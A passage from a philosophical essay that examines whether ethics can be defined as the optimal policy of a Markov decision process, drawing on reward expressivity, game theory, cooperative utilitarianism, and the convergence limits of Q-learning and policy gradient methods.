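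In a finite MDP, which has finitely many policies that fix one action per state, a single reward can reproduce an ordering that puts safety strictly before achievement. Suppose that any departure from the safest of these policies loses at least 0.5 in safety and gains at most 100 in achievement. If safety is weighted more than 200 times as heavily as achievement, the loss always outweighs the gain, and the agent picks the safest policy. This works only because the possible gains are limited. With a weight of 250, the agent would give up 0.5 in safety to gain 1,000 in achievement, whereas a person who puts safety strictly first would refuse however large the gain. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward expressing it in all of them.

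But strict orderings may be the wrong thing to imitate. Knoks and Slavkovik object that such orderings make one value outrank another in every situation. Someone should break a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child, but in other situations a promise may matter more than somebody's welfare. The lower values in a strict ordering also rarely affect the choice, because two policies rarely tie exactly on the first value. Knoks and Slavkovik also object that achievement belongs to self-interest, not morality. If achievement ranks above comfort, and comfort is an ethical value, the agent will sometimes put its own interests ahead of what is morally better.

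### One number for every consideration

That last objection comes from Knoks and Slavkovik's view that prudence and morality are separate domains, each with its own reward function. On this view, an act is morally right if it belongs to the policy that maximises the moral reward. An agent's behaviour counts as moral only because of the policy behind it.

Within each domain, a single reward hides the separate considerations for and against an act. Smoking a cigarette is good for a smoker because he enjoys it and bad for him because it harms his lungs. A reward function gives the cigarette one number, which can't show that it is good in one respect and bad in another. A moral reward has the same problem. Somebody who breaks a promise to have dinner with a friend in order to rescue a child does the right thing, but the promise still counts for something, which is why she owes her friend an apology.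 If the reward for the rescue is 99, nobody can tell from the number whether it is 100 for the child minus 1 for the promise or 99 for the child alone. Knoks and Slavkovik think that separate rewards for separate values partly solve this problem.

Knoks and Slavkovik apply their analysis to an early proposal by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, who argued in 2016 that reinforcement learning is a suitable framework for ethical decisions. In one of their examples, "Cake or Death", an agent doesn't know whether the ethical thing to do is to bake people a cake or to kill three people. It can act at once or first ask a companion which is ethical. As Knoks and Slavkovik describe it, baking earns a reward of 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. If the two possibilities are equally likely, a wrong guess earns nothing and asking carries no penalty, then asking first earns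 2 on average, compared with 1.5 for killing at once and 0.5 for baking at once. The optimal policy is therefore to ask, which Abel, MacGlashan and Littman call sensible.

Knoks and Slavkovik point out that this makes killing three people the morally best act in one of the two states, and that every moral policy includes it. They compare this to an agent that is unsure whether it is rational to eat nutritious food or to kill itself, and asks before acting. The example might be a joke, or might represent only what the agent thinks possible. Even so, it shows that the mathematics allows anything to count as the "true" ethical utility, just as it allowed the torturer's reward.

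They add that the learned policy is moral only by accident, because the agent picks it for its high expected reward. This objection seems less fair. The reward in the example is *meant* to be moral, and an agent that does its best to meet a moral standard it is unsure of behaves much as a conscientious person would.

Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss a version of Pac-Man in which Noothigattu and colleagues trained a player to avoid eating ghosts. The player learned one policy from the game's score and another from demonstrations by players who spared the ghosts, and a separate component chose between the two at each step. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the reward inferred from the demonstrations mixes the game's own aims with the ban on eating ghosts. They conclude that the system has no moral reward, so there is no basis for calling its behaviour moral or immoral. Their conclusion is right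 about the system's design but too strict as a test of conduct. If eating ghosts were wrong, a player that spared them would be acting rightly by *our* standard, whatever rewards were used to train it.

### Is a reward maximiser a utilitarian?

Maximising reward need not be utilitarian, though critics sometimes object that it is. In an MDP, the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time, averaged over the possible outcomes by probability. This calculation doesn't add across people, and the rewards don't have to measure happiness. For example, a reward of −1 for each lie the agent tells, and 0 for everything else, ignores everybody's welfare.

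The objection is stronger when the reward is meant to reflect how well off people are. Suppose a baker has one spare loaf a day for two hungry neighbours, and cares most about whichever of them gets less in the long run. He should divide the bread evenly. But if he maximises a weighted sum of their loaves, equal weights make him indifferent between sharing and giving everything to one neighbour, and unequal weights make him feed only one. Skalse and Abate's result, which they describe as an analogue of Harsanyi's theorem, implies that if a moral ranking depends only on each person's expected total welfare, a single reward can express it only as a weighted sum of those totals. Under that condition, reward maximisation does build in a form of utilitarianism. The baker can avoid this by recording in the state who has had less so far and rewarding himself for feeding that person, but he is then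 rewarding fairness as well as welfare.

Adding rewards over time causes a different problem, even for the man who loses 1 for each lie. Suppose one lie today would prevent a situation in which he would tell two lies tomorrow. At γ = 0.9, lying today loses him 1 and tomorrow's two lies would lose him 1.8, so he maximises his reward by lying today. Many people who think lying is wrong would say he must not lie today, even to save himself from lying more later. At γ = 0.4, tomorrow's lies would lose him only 0.8, so he would refuse to lie today, but only because he gives tomorrow so little weight.

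Some philosophers reply that any moral theory can be restated as maximising something, which they call consequentialising the theory. They count whatever the theory forbids as a bad outcome, and they let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is acting and when. The man who refuses to lie could then be maximising "not lying now". The reward of 1 for obeying a rule restates any rule that fixes one action per state in this way, so the reply is correct for a great many theories.

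The philosopher Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that some moral theories can't be written as forms of consequentialism if consequentialism is to mean anything definite. One kind allows for dilemmas in which a person does wrong whatever she does. A finite MDP can't represent such dilemmas if optimal means right, because it always has an optimal policy and so there is always something right to do. Theories that rank outcomes differently at different times are also hard to write as a reward. Under such a theory, a man may rank telling two lies tomorrow above telling one today, then tomorrow wish he had told the one. An MDP ranks futures the same way from one day to the next.

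A reward chosen to match a moral theory can't explain why acts are right or wrong. If lying has a reward of −1 because it is wrong, we can't also say that it is wrong because it has a reward of −1. This is a serious problem for Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho. Their optimal policy would be ethical under *any* moral theory restated in this way, but only because the theory had determined what was ethical before anyone calculated the optimum.

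### Beyond duty

Morality leaves people a good deal of freedom. Suppose a village collects for flood victims in spring and again in autumn, and everybody who can afford it ought to give at least once. They may give in spring, in autumn or both times, but never giving is unacceptable. If all three acceptable policies were optimal, then giving and withholding would both be optimal in each season, and never giving would also be optimal, for the same reason as the traffic officer's mixed rules.

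Abel and colleagues' weaker standard does help here. If each gift earns a reward of 1 and we ignore discounting, giving twice is worth 2, giving once is worth 1 and never giving is worth 0. A threshold of 1 then separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable one. It also allows for supererogation, meaning good acts beyond what duty requires, because somebody who gives twice does more than she has to, while somebody who gives once does nothing wrong.

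But the threshold view abandons the Madrid paper's definition, which says the ethical policy is the optimal one. Under that definition, everybody who gives only once is acting unethically. So is a nurse who does her own job well but doesn't volunteer for the plague ward, if volunteering would be better still. On the threshold view, many ethical policies aren't optimal, and somebody has to decide where the threshold lies, as with the EverBetter Wine.

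### Values that resist comparison

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother, who lived only for him, and leaving to join the Free French. Suppose he judges that neither choice is better. If they were exactly equal, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But learning that the Free French had slightly better boots wouldn't settle the matter, so the choices don't seem to be equal either.

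A reward function cannot represent incomparable options, because given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can encode only goals that involve no incomparability or incommensurability (the lack of a common scale). Bowling and colleagues also distinguish indifference, which completeness allows, from having no preference at all, and mention justice and mercy as virtues that may not be comparable.

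A defender of completeness can say that the student's choices do have an order but he doesn't know it. If he is very unsure which ranks higher, better boots won't make him sure. This explains the case about as well as incomparability does, and it is hard to see what evidence would decide between the two explanations. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation when somebody knows everything relevant about both lives and still can't rank them.

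Another option is to use a list of rewards instead of a single one. Vamplew (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommends this where values or stakeholders conflict. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that lists can express much more than a single reward can. For every non-degenerate set of policies that fix one action per state, some list of rewards characterises the set. Two rewards are enough for the traffic officer. The first gives her +1 for "left" in the east and −1 for "left" in the west, and the second gives the opposite. If both totals must be zero or above after one visit to each town, ignoring discounting, only the two consistent rules pass.

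Using separate rewards removes the guarantee that one policy is best. If the student has one reward for his mother and another for France, each choice may be better on one and worse on the other. He can then rule out policies that are worse on both, such as leaving home and never reaching the Free French, but he can't calculate which of the remaining ones to follow. If values really are incomparable, that is the correct result, and an MDP with a single reward would give him a definite recommendation only because somebody had chosen a numerical weight for his mother.

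### Doing the right thing for the wrong reason

In 1785 Kant described a shopkeeper who charges even inexperienced customers a fair price, because honesty is good for business. Kant thought the man does what duty requires, but that his act has no moral worth because he doesn't do it out of duty. The patient shopkeeper with her scales is in the same position. Her neighbour, who hates to lose people's trust, follows exactly the same policy for a different reward. If we judge only policies, we have to judge the two of them equally.

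A reward may also miss differences in character that never show in behaviour. The definition of an optimal policy distinguishes the shopkeeper who is always honest from the one who would cheat only if customers shunned her. But Abel and colleagues judge policies by their value from the starting state, so if both shopkeepers start out trusted, any reward will give their policies the same value.

Knoks and Slavkovik's category of "fitting" responses distinguishes between motives in their charity example, but not in their application to reinforcement learning. In the example, somebody who gives to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying gets things right, and somebody who gives to look good does not. In reinforcement learning, they say that choosing an action is fitting because it belongs to the optimal policy. The vain donor and the compassionate one choose the same action in the same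 state, so both responses are fitting by that test. To tell them apart, a designer would have to include the donor's reasons in the description of the state or the action. But if reward motivates the agent, a bonus for giving out of compassion would be another reward for the vain donor to seek.

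## What is optimal when other people are choosing too?

Even a reward function that captured every duty and motive would belong to a model with only one chooser. The existence theorem takes as given the one in five chance that a day of honest weight wins the shopkeeper's customers back. Real customers decide for themselves when to forgive, and her optimal policy depends on what they decide. With her earnings and her discount factor of 0.9 as before:

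| What customers do after shunning her | Her optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Return with a one in five chance after each honest day | Honest in both states |
| Never return | Honest when trusted, short when shunned |
| Return after one day, whatever she does | Short in both states |

If customers never return, honesty towards the few who remain gains her nothing. If they always return after a day, cheating is worth about 40.7 to her when they trust her, compared with 30 for constant honesty.

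In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the stochastic game, a model with several players. It has states, like an MDP, but every player picks an action, and the next state and each player's reward depend on all the actions. If everybody else follows a fixed rule that depends only on the state, the remaining player faces an ordinary MDP. The theorem then guarantees her a best response, a policy that is optimal against those rules. But the other players are also looking for best responses, which depend on her policy.

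Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. A discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions always has one, though the players may need to randomise. This guarantee is much weaker than the one for a single agent, because all the optimal policies of an MDP have the same value, whereas one equilibrium can be worse for everybody than another, and no player can get from the worse one to the better one alone. The exception is a two-player game with exactly opposed interests, for which Shapley proved that there is a single value and that each player has a policy that secures it. Most moral questions don't involve exactly opposed interests, because people usually have something to gain from each other.

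### Cheese for honey

Suppose a cheesemaker and a beekeeper swap sealed crates every week. Each can send good or bad produce, and neither knows what the other has sent until the crate arrives.

| | Good honey | Bad honey |
|---|---|---|
| Good cheese | 3 each | Cheesemaker 0, beekeeper 5 |
| Bad cheese | Cheesemaker 5, beekeeper 0 | 1 each |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. In a single swap, each trader does better by sending bad produce whatever the other sends, yet if both do so they get 1 each when they could have had 3. In the usual terms, sending good produce is cooperating and sending bad produce is defecting. Weekly swaps give each trader a chance to respond to what the other did before. At a discount factor of 0.9, the cheesemaker can expect the following:

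| Beekeeper's strategy | If she always cooperates | If she always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 |
| Cooperates until first betrayed, then always defects | 30 | 14 |
| Always defects | 0 | 10 |

The 14 consists of 5 in the first week and then 1 a week forever, which is worth 9 after discounting.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) proves that when the future matters enough, no strategy is best regardless of the other player's strategy. If the beekeeper always defects, the cheesemaker should defect from the first week, because sending him good cheese gains her nothing. If he retaliates forever after one betrayal, she should cooperate from the first week, as long as her discount factor is above ½. A strategy that adapts to his behavior can't be best against both, because she has to make her first choice before she has seen any of it. Adding history to the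 state therefore doesn't help here, though it solved many problems for rewards.

She does have an optimal policy if she can assign probabilities to the beekeeper's strategies. If she is sure that he is either a constant defector or a permanent retaliator, she should start by cooperating whenever she thinks the chance that he is a retaliator is more than 1 in 17. This is the best defense of the single-agent model, and people often think about strangers this way. But what he does depends partly on what he expects of her, so she can't settle her probabilities before either of them has decided how to behave.

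It also matters whether the swaps have a known end. The shopkeeper gave honest weight as long as she had at least six days of trading left, but if the two traders both know which week is the last, they have reason to defect from the start. Both have reason to defect in the last week. Nothing they do in the week before can then affect the last week, so they have reason to defect in that week too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week, however many there are.

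### Many stable ways to live

Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against each other. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and a second with 62. These wins don't show that reciprocity is the best policy, because which rule does best depends on the other entries. Axelrod reports that a more forgiving version, tit for two tats, would have averaged 532 points in the first tournament, compared with the winner's 504.

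A population's customs can also prevent better ones from spreading. If everybody always defects, a single newcomer who plays tit for tat gets 9 from each partner, while the defectors get 10 from each other. Newcomers can spread if they arrive in a group and more than one in 21 of their dealings are with each other, because each newcomer gets 30 from another newcomer. Once tit for tat is common, a lone newcomer who always defects gets only 14 from each partner and can't spread.

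Axelrod's notion of stability allows a newcomer to do exactly as well as the established players. Evolutionary stability is stricter, and Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argue in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no strategy without randomness has it. If a few players of tit for two tats join a population that plays tit for tat, the two rules always cooperate with each other, so they score the same until a third strategy arrives. Against a player who defects once and then copies the other's last move, tit for tat gets stuck in alternating retaliation and scores about 23.7, while tit for two tats ignores the first defection and scores 27. Tit for two tats then spreads, though a different third strategy might have favoured a harsher rule.

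The instability disappears if players sometimes make mistakes. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a strategy can then be stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Constant defection also meets this condition, because the best response to a partner who will defect whatever happens is always to defect. García and van Veelen likewise note that repetition can sustain cooperative strategies but that uncooperative ones can be stable too. These models may also be a poor guide to how morality evolved, since, according to *Game theory in biology*, such games don't obviously resemble how real organisms usually interact.

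*On Nash Equilibrium and Evolutionarily Stable States* states the general result, called the folk theorem, for infinitely repeated games. If the players are patient enough, every achievable set of payoffs that gives each player more than her minimax payoff can result from some equilibrium. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest that the others can hold her to. In the trade of cheese for honey, it is 1 a week, because a trader who always defects can't get less.

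Some of the equilibria are very unfair. Suppose the cheesemaker always sends good cheese, while the beekeeper alternates weekly between good and bad honey. If either departs from this pattern, both send bad produce from then on. At the start of a week when bad honey is due, keeping to the pattern is worth about 14.2 to the cheesemaker, and departing from it is worth 10. When good honey is due, the values are 15.8 and 14. She therefore does best to keep to the pattern, and the beekeeper, who averages 4 a week to her 1.5, has no reason to depart from it either.

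If the ethical policy is whatever is optimal given one's conditions, and those conditions include other people's behaviour, then both of them are acting ethically. Appealing to cooperation alone doesn't easily rule out this conclusion. The arrangement lasts, and together they get 5.5 a week out of a possible 6, so it might count as one of the near-optimal sets of norms in which Sterelny and Fraser find moral truth.

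### Two people with the same aim

It would be natural to blame all this on selfishness. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, shows that the problem remains when nobody is selfish. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. Neither can influence the other, and both care only about the total good that results:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
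| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes. Whiff has done the best he could, because pushing alone would have produced 0 instead of 6, and the same is true of Poof. Both have obeyed act-utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one with the best consequences in the circumstances, but the result is 4 short of the best possible. They would also have obeyed it if both had pushed. Regan argues that whenever a group does as well as it possibly can, every member has done the best available act given what the others do, but that every member doing so does not guarantee the best group result.

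The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that rational people of good will, who know all this about each other, will choose the actions that lead to the highest total, so Whiff and Poof will both push. Regan agrees that they obviously should, but replies that act-utilitarianism isn't what makes it obvious. Under that theory, if Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, Whiff shouldn't push either. If Whiff is unsure what Poof will do, pushing has the higher expected value only when he thinks there is more than a 3/8 chance that Poof will push. Two kind people who each suspect the other of timidity could therefore both hold back.

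Doing whatever would be best if both people did it doesn't always work. In another of Regan's cases, one push produces 4, two pushes produce 3 and no push produces 0, so exactly one of them should push. If they have to follow the same rule and nothing distinguishes them, the best rule is for each to push with probability 0.8, which produces 3.2 on average. A random rule here beats every fixed rule the two could share, which can't happen in a finite, discounted MDP.

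Peter Singer and others have suggested dividing the credit for a joint result among those who contribute. Regan shows that this can make things worse. Suppose a benefit of 50 requires sixty people, each of whom could instead produce 1 alone, and fifty-nine are already taking part. If Jones joined as the sixtieth, his share of the credit would be 50/60, less than the 1 he could produce alone, so he would stay away and the whole benefit would be lost.

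Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, traces the problem to the idea that a moral agent first finds out what the world is like and then picks the best option. The world includes other moral agents, whose actions depend partly on what they think they ought to do. An ethical theory that everyone follows therefore changes the circumstances in which each person applies it.

### Does humanity have a survival policy?

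Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho set up their MDP with the actions, perceptions and rewards of a single human being, but when they conclude that some objective policy maximises humanity's chances of survival, the chooser seems to be humanity. In an MDP for humanity, each state would describe the whole world, and each action would be a list of what every living person does. If there are finitely many states and lists, the theorem applies and an optimal joint policy exists. But nobody chooses a whole list, because each person controls only one entry.

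Suppose an asteroid is approaching, and two countries that can't communicate must each choose between launching a rocket and building shelters. If both launch, the two rockets together would deflect the asteroid, and humanity would have a 99% chance of survival. If both build shelters, the chance would be 90%. If one launches and the other builds, the single rocket would break the asteroid into fragments, only one country would have shelters, and the chance would be 60%.

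The optimal joint policy is for both countries to launch. A country that launches while the other builds shelters lowers humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 60%, so launching is the better choice for either country only if it thinks the other is more than about 43% likely to launch. "The policy that maximises human survival" could therefore mean the best plan for both countries or the best choice for one of them, given what the other will do. The Madrid paper doesn't distinguish between these, and they can require opposite actions even though both countries have the reward it recommends. Parfit's optimific principles raise a similar problem, since a principle that would be best if everyone accepted it may be harmful if only a few people follow it.

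Ties also matter more when other people are choosing. When the shopkeeper could wrap flour in brown or white paper, it didn't matter which optimal policy she followed. But if it's equally good for everyone to drive on the left or for everyone to drive on the right, two drivers who each follow their part of an optimal joint policy may collide. They need to follow the same joint policy, so it isn't enough for them to know that a best one exists.

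When everybody has the same reward, an optimal joint policy is an equilibrium. If all the others do their parts, nobody can improve the result by doing something else, because it is already the best possible. People who trusted each other to follow the policy would therefore have no reason to leave it. When rewards differ, an optimal joint policy may not be an equilibrium. Two good crates a week give the traders their highest combined total, but either would gain by cheating in a single swap.

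### Joining whoever is willing

Regan's own remedy is cooperative utilitarianism. An agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences. She then does her part in the best plan for that group, given how everybody outside it will behave. If Whiff and Poof are both willing, both push. If Poof isn't, Whiff is a group of one and should do whatever is best given Poof's actual behaviour. The country with the rocket would launch only if the other country was willing to cooperate.

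Regan calls a theory adaptable if its followers, however many there are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everybody else does. He offers a proof that no theory of the form "do the act which..." can be adaptable. The Madrid definition seems to have this form, because under it an action is ethical if the optimal policy selects it in the present state. The proof doesn't apply to Regan's own theory, which also requires a way of deciding. Not pushing might be Whiff's best act given what Poof did, but a Whiff who never looked for a partner has not followed the theory.

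One objection is that the first step is circular, because whether Whiff is willing depends on whether Poof is, and vice versa. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed an earlier version of the idea, by the economist Roy Harrod, as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan argues that a properly stated version is neither. He concedes that the procedure itself may have consequences that his definition of success ignores. For example, searching for partners takes time, and there might not be enough before an asteroid hits.

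This is the most promising remedy for a survival policy, because it tells people what to do when only some of them are willing. It assumes that the cooperators already agree on which consequences are good, so it can't help the cheesemaker and the beekeeper, who want different things. Hayward concludes from such cases that an agent has two fundamental kinds of reason, one to do the best she can individually and another to do her part in what is best for the group, and that neither replaces the other.

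### Becoming somebody others can trust

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tried to show that even people with different aims have reason to cooperate. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action that is best for her given what others do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate too, even when she could gain by cheating them, and acts like a straightforward maximiser with everyone else. Gauthier argued that constrained maximisers do better, because others can often tell which disposition someone has.

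Take single swaps between strangers, with the payoffs of the cheese and honey. Let *r* be the fraction of people who are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other with probability *p* and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability *q*, and otherwise both defect. The average payoffs are

$$\text{constrained: } 1 + 2rp - (1-r)q \qquad \text{straightforward: } 1 + 4rq$$

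If half of all people are constrained, a person does better by being constrained when *p* is more than 2.5 times *q*. If only one in ten is, *p* must be more than 6.5 times *q*. So Gauthier's argument works where people read each other well and trustworthy people are fairly common, but it doesn't work for a gifted liar.

Gauthier's agents don't fit into an MDP, because other people respond to a constrained maximiser's *policy*, including what she would do in situations that never arise. A customer who could read faces might avoid the shopkeeper who would cheat if shunned, even though she has never given short weight. Computer scientists have studied an exact version of this, in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. If both traders submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, each gets 3 in a single swap, and neither gains by switching, because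 a trader who submits anything else gets at most 1. But there is a folk theorem for such programs too, so transparency, like repetition, doesn't single out a fair arrangement.

The main philosophical difficulty comes at the moment of acting. Once the beekeeper has sent good honey, the cheesemaker would still get 5 for bad cheese and only 3 for good. Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit denied this, arguing that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. A man who is being robbed might do well to take a drug that makes him immune to threats, but that doesn't make his actions under the drug rational. The dispute resembles the one about whether Eve is at fault for being unable to bind herself, and is no more settled.

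Like Sterelny and Fraser's account of norms, Gauthier's argument also leaves out people who have nothing to offer, however trustworthy they are.

### Choosing what everyone should do

The economist John Roemer thinks both traders can cooperate without threats or long memories. In *How We Cooperate* (Roemer 2019), he argues that people who cooperate take the actions they would like others to take, which he calls Kantian optimisation. The cheesemaker compares a world where both send good produce with one where both send bad, and picks the first because she gets 3 rather than 1. Roemer stresses that she needn't be an altruist, since she has ordinary preferences and only asks a different question about them. He argues that this isn't irrational. He thinks that explaining cooperation by equilibria with punishment forces it into a theory made for something else, and calls the attempt "Ptolemaic",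 after the astronomer whose system needed ever more complications to keep the Earth at the centre.

When people differ, there may be no single action that they would all want everyone to take. Roemer (2018) therefore uses a test that allows them to act differently. A set of efforts passes if nobody would want to multiply everyone's effort by the same number. He states a theorem that if each person's payoff always rises, or always falls, as the others do more, then any set that passes is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody doing worse.

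Suppose two families cut peat from a shared bog. Each hour of cutting brings in 16 minus the total hours the two families work, because the good peat runs out. The effort of working *E* hours reduces the strong family's net gain by *E*²/2 and the weak family's by *E*².

| | Strong family | Weak family | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each responds best to the other | 4.4 hours, worth 28.6 | 2.9 hours, worth 16.9 | 45.5 |
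| Kantian optimisation | 4 hours, worth 32 | 2 hours, worth 16 | 48 |

If both families' hours in the lower row are multiplied by *r*, the strong family gets 64*r* − 32*r*² and the weak family gets 32*r* − 16*r*². Both expressions are highest at *r* = 1, so neither family would want to scale both families' hours up or down. The total of 48 is the largest possible. Yet the weak family is worse off than when each family looked after itself, and it could reasonably refuse to take part.

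Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, proposes avoiding this by comparing gains instead of efforts. People count as behaving alike if their actions together divide the gains from cooperation equally or proportionally, with each person's gain measured from what they would get without it. Everybody then does better than in the uncooperative outcome. This would satisfy the weak family, but somebody has to choose between equal and proportional shares and decide that the uncooperative outcome is a fair starting point. It probably isn't fair if the strong family got its strength by taking the other's food.

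Kantian optimisation is also risky among people who don't practise it. A cheesemaker who always did what she would like both traders to do would get 0 every week if the beekeeper always defected. A country that reasoned this way would launch its rocket without checking whether the other country would launch too. Adding Regan's first step would protect them, as long as they could find out who was willing to cooperate.

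## Can anyone find, learn or follow the optimal policy?

Finding out who will cooperate is a small part of what people would have to learn to act optimally. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho claim that people can learn the objective ethic from experience and put it into practice. They rely on Watkins and Dayan's theorem about Q-learning and on the policy gradient theorem. Both theorems are sound, but their conditions are very hard to meet in a human life.

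### Trying everything, forever

Q-learning keeps a table with one estimate for each action in each state. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives a reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′, it revises one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate, α, sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose α is 0.1 and the patient shopkeeper values honest weight at 20 while customers trust her, which is her highest estimate for that state. A day of honest trade earns 3 and keeps their trust, so the bracket comes to 3 + 18 − 20 = 1, and her estimate rises to 20.1. This is still far below the correct value of 30.

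The lecture notes *Q-Learning* give the conditions under which all the estimates converge to the correct values. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each action in each state, the learning rates must add up to infinity, so that the agent can recover from any bad first guess, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that lucky and unlucky results average out. A rate of 1/*n* on the *n*th try meets both conditions on the rates.

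The agent has to keep trying actions that look bad. Suppose instead that the shopkeeper starts with every estimate at zero, cheats on her first day, and then always takes the action with the highest estimate. She will never give honest weight to customers who trust her. Cheating always earns something, so its estimate stays above zero, while the estimate for honesty stays at zero because she never tries it.

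A realistic learner could settle for good estimates instead of perfect ones, but it still couldn't try every action in every situation even once. If 40 yes-or-no features describe a situation, such as whether the customer is poor and whether he has paid in advance, there are about 1.1 trillion possible situations. With ten actions in each, trying every combination once, at one per second, would take about 348,000 years, and each further feature would double that time.

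People generalise, so a child who burns her hand on one stove doesn't need to touch the others. The Madrid paper's own diagram shows a person whose behaviour comes from a deep neural network, which generalises in roughly this way. But the theorem concerns a table with a separate entry for every combination, and Q-learning with a neural network can fail to converge. Generalising also requires judging which situations are alike. Somebody who has learned not to defraud customers still has to decide whether a comforting lie to a dying man is the same sort of thing.

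Experience helps even less if the reward is the survival of humanity. Humanity has survived so far, so everyone has received the same reward whatever they did, and nobody would be left to learn from the first different one. People can sensibly study smaller disasters to work out what might cause a larger one, but this relies on a theory of how the world works, and neither of the paper's theorems guarantees that the theory is right.

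### Small improvements

For a policy with adjustable settings, θ, and an expected reward, *J*, the policy gradient theorem gives this direction of improvement:

$$\nabla_{\theta} J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta} \ln \pi(s,a;\theta)\; Q^{\pi_{\theta}}(s,a)\right]$$

Roughly speaking, the agent makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than the alternatives, assuming the agent then keeps behaving as it does now. This is like climbing in fog by always stepping uphill, which leads to a summit but not necessarily the highest one.

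Take the version of the shopkeeper's story in which customers never return once they shun her. Suppose honesty is a general habit, so that she gives honest weight with the same probability every day, whatever people think of her. If she starts out trusted, her value is:

| Probability of honest weight | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5 |
| 0.1 | 24.7 |
| 0.6 | 22.6 |
| 0.9 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 30.0 |

Someone who always cheats her customers does worse if she is occasionally honest, because she gives up some of her gains and still eventually loses the customers. If she starts out honest on fewer than about 59% of days and keeps making small changes that improve her results, she ends up always cheating. To reach better results through small changes, she would first have to accept worse ones.

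Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, note that even for simple problems, researchers generally expect policy gradient methods to reach only a stationary point, where no small change brings an immediate improvement. They identify conditions that make every such point optimal, and show that several classic problems meet them. Without such conditions, the guarantees are weaker. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (2019) proves, under some assumptions, that a modified method reaches a policy that is essentially the best among nearby policies.

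If the policy has a separate setting for each action in each state, a common version of the method eventually finds the best policy. But *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can take very long, even if the agent always knows the exact direction of improvement. In the worst cases, the number of steps is at least the number of states raised to a power that itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). The problem therefore gets much harder as the agent gives more weight to future rewards, which is a difficulty for anyone who thinks morality is about the long run.

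The Madrid paper's version of the theorem also assumes that the agent's starting state doesn't affect how often it visits each state in the long run. This assumption fails for the orchard, which stays felled once somebody fells it.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The orchard is also a problem for Q-learning, because its owner can't fell the same trees infinitely often. Much reinforcement learning theory avoids such cases by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without this assumption.

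Like Leike and Hutter, they consider agents that are guaranteed, in every computable world, to eventually act as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. Such an agent can't permanently give up on any course of action. Suppose it stopped trying something after the hundredth attempt. In some computable world exactly like its own up to that point, the next attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent would fail to follow the best policy in that world for the rest of its life, so the guarantee would fail.

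An agent that keeps trying everything will eventually try something fatal. If a dangerous action has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand attempts and about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer gets any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. A person in that state would be severely limited, because even a pen is dangerous enough that some hospitals take it away from patients. The proof assumes that no course of action in the agent's actual world leads to near-maximal rewards forever.

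One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

This result shows that the danger isn't limited to Q-learning. A more sophisticated exploration method wouldn't remove it if the agent still had to meet the same guarantee. The result doesn't directly refute the Madrid argument, because it concerns agents that must allow for any computable world, while the paper assumes a finite MDP.

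An agent can give up the guarantee instead. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of ½. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. At first, the second action is worth trying, because one early try followed by whatever then looks best is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, a later try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should stop trying it. Stopping is reasonable, but it means the agent will never find out if the second action starts giving a reward of 1 at step 200.

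Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves its exploring to a mentor. It asks the mentor to act when it expects to learn a lot from watching, which happens less and less often. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor. When tested in a simple world with a trap and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the agents that explore everything.

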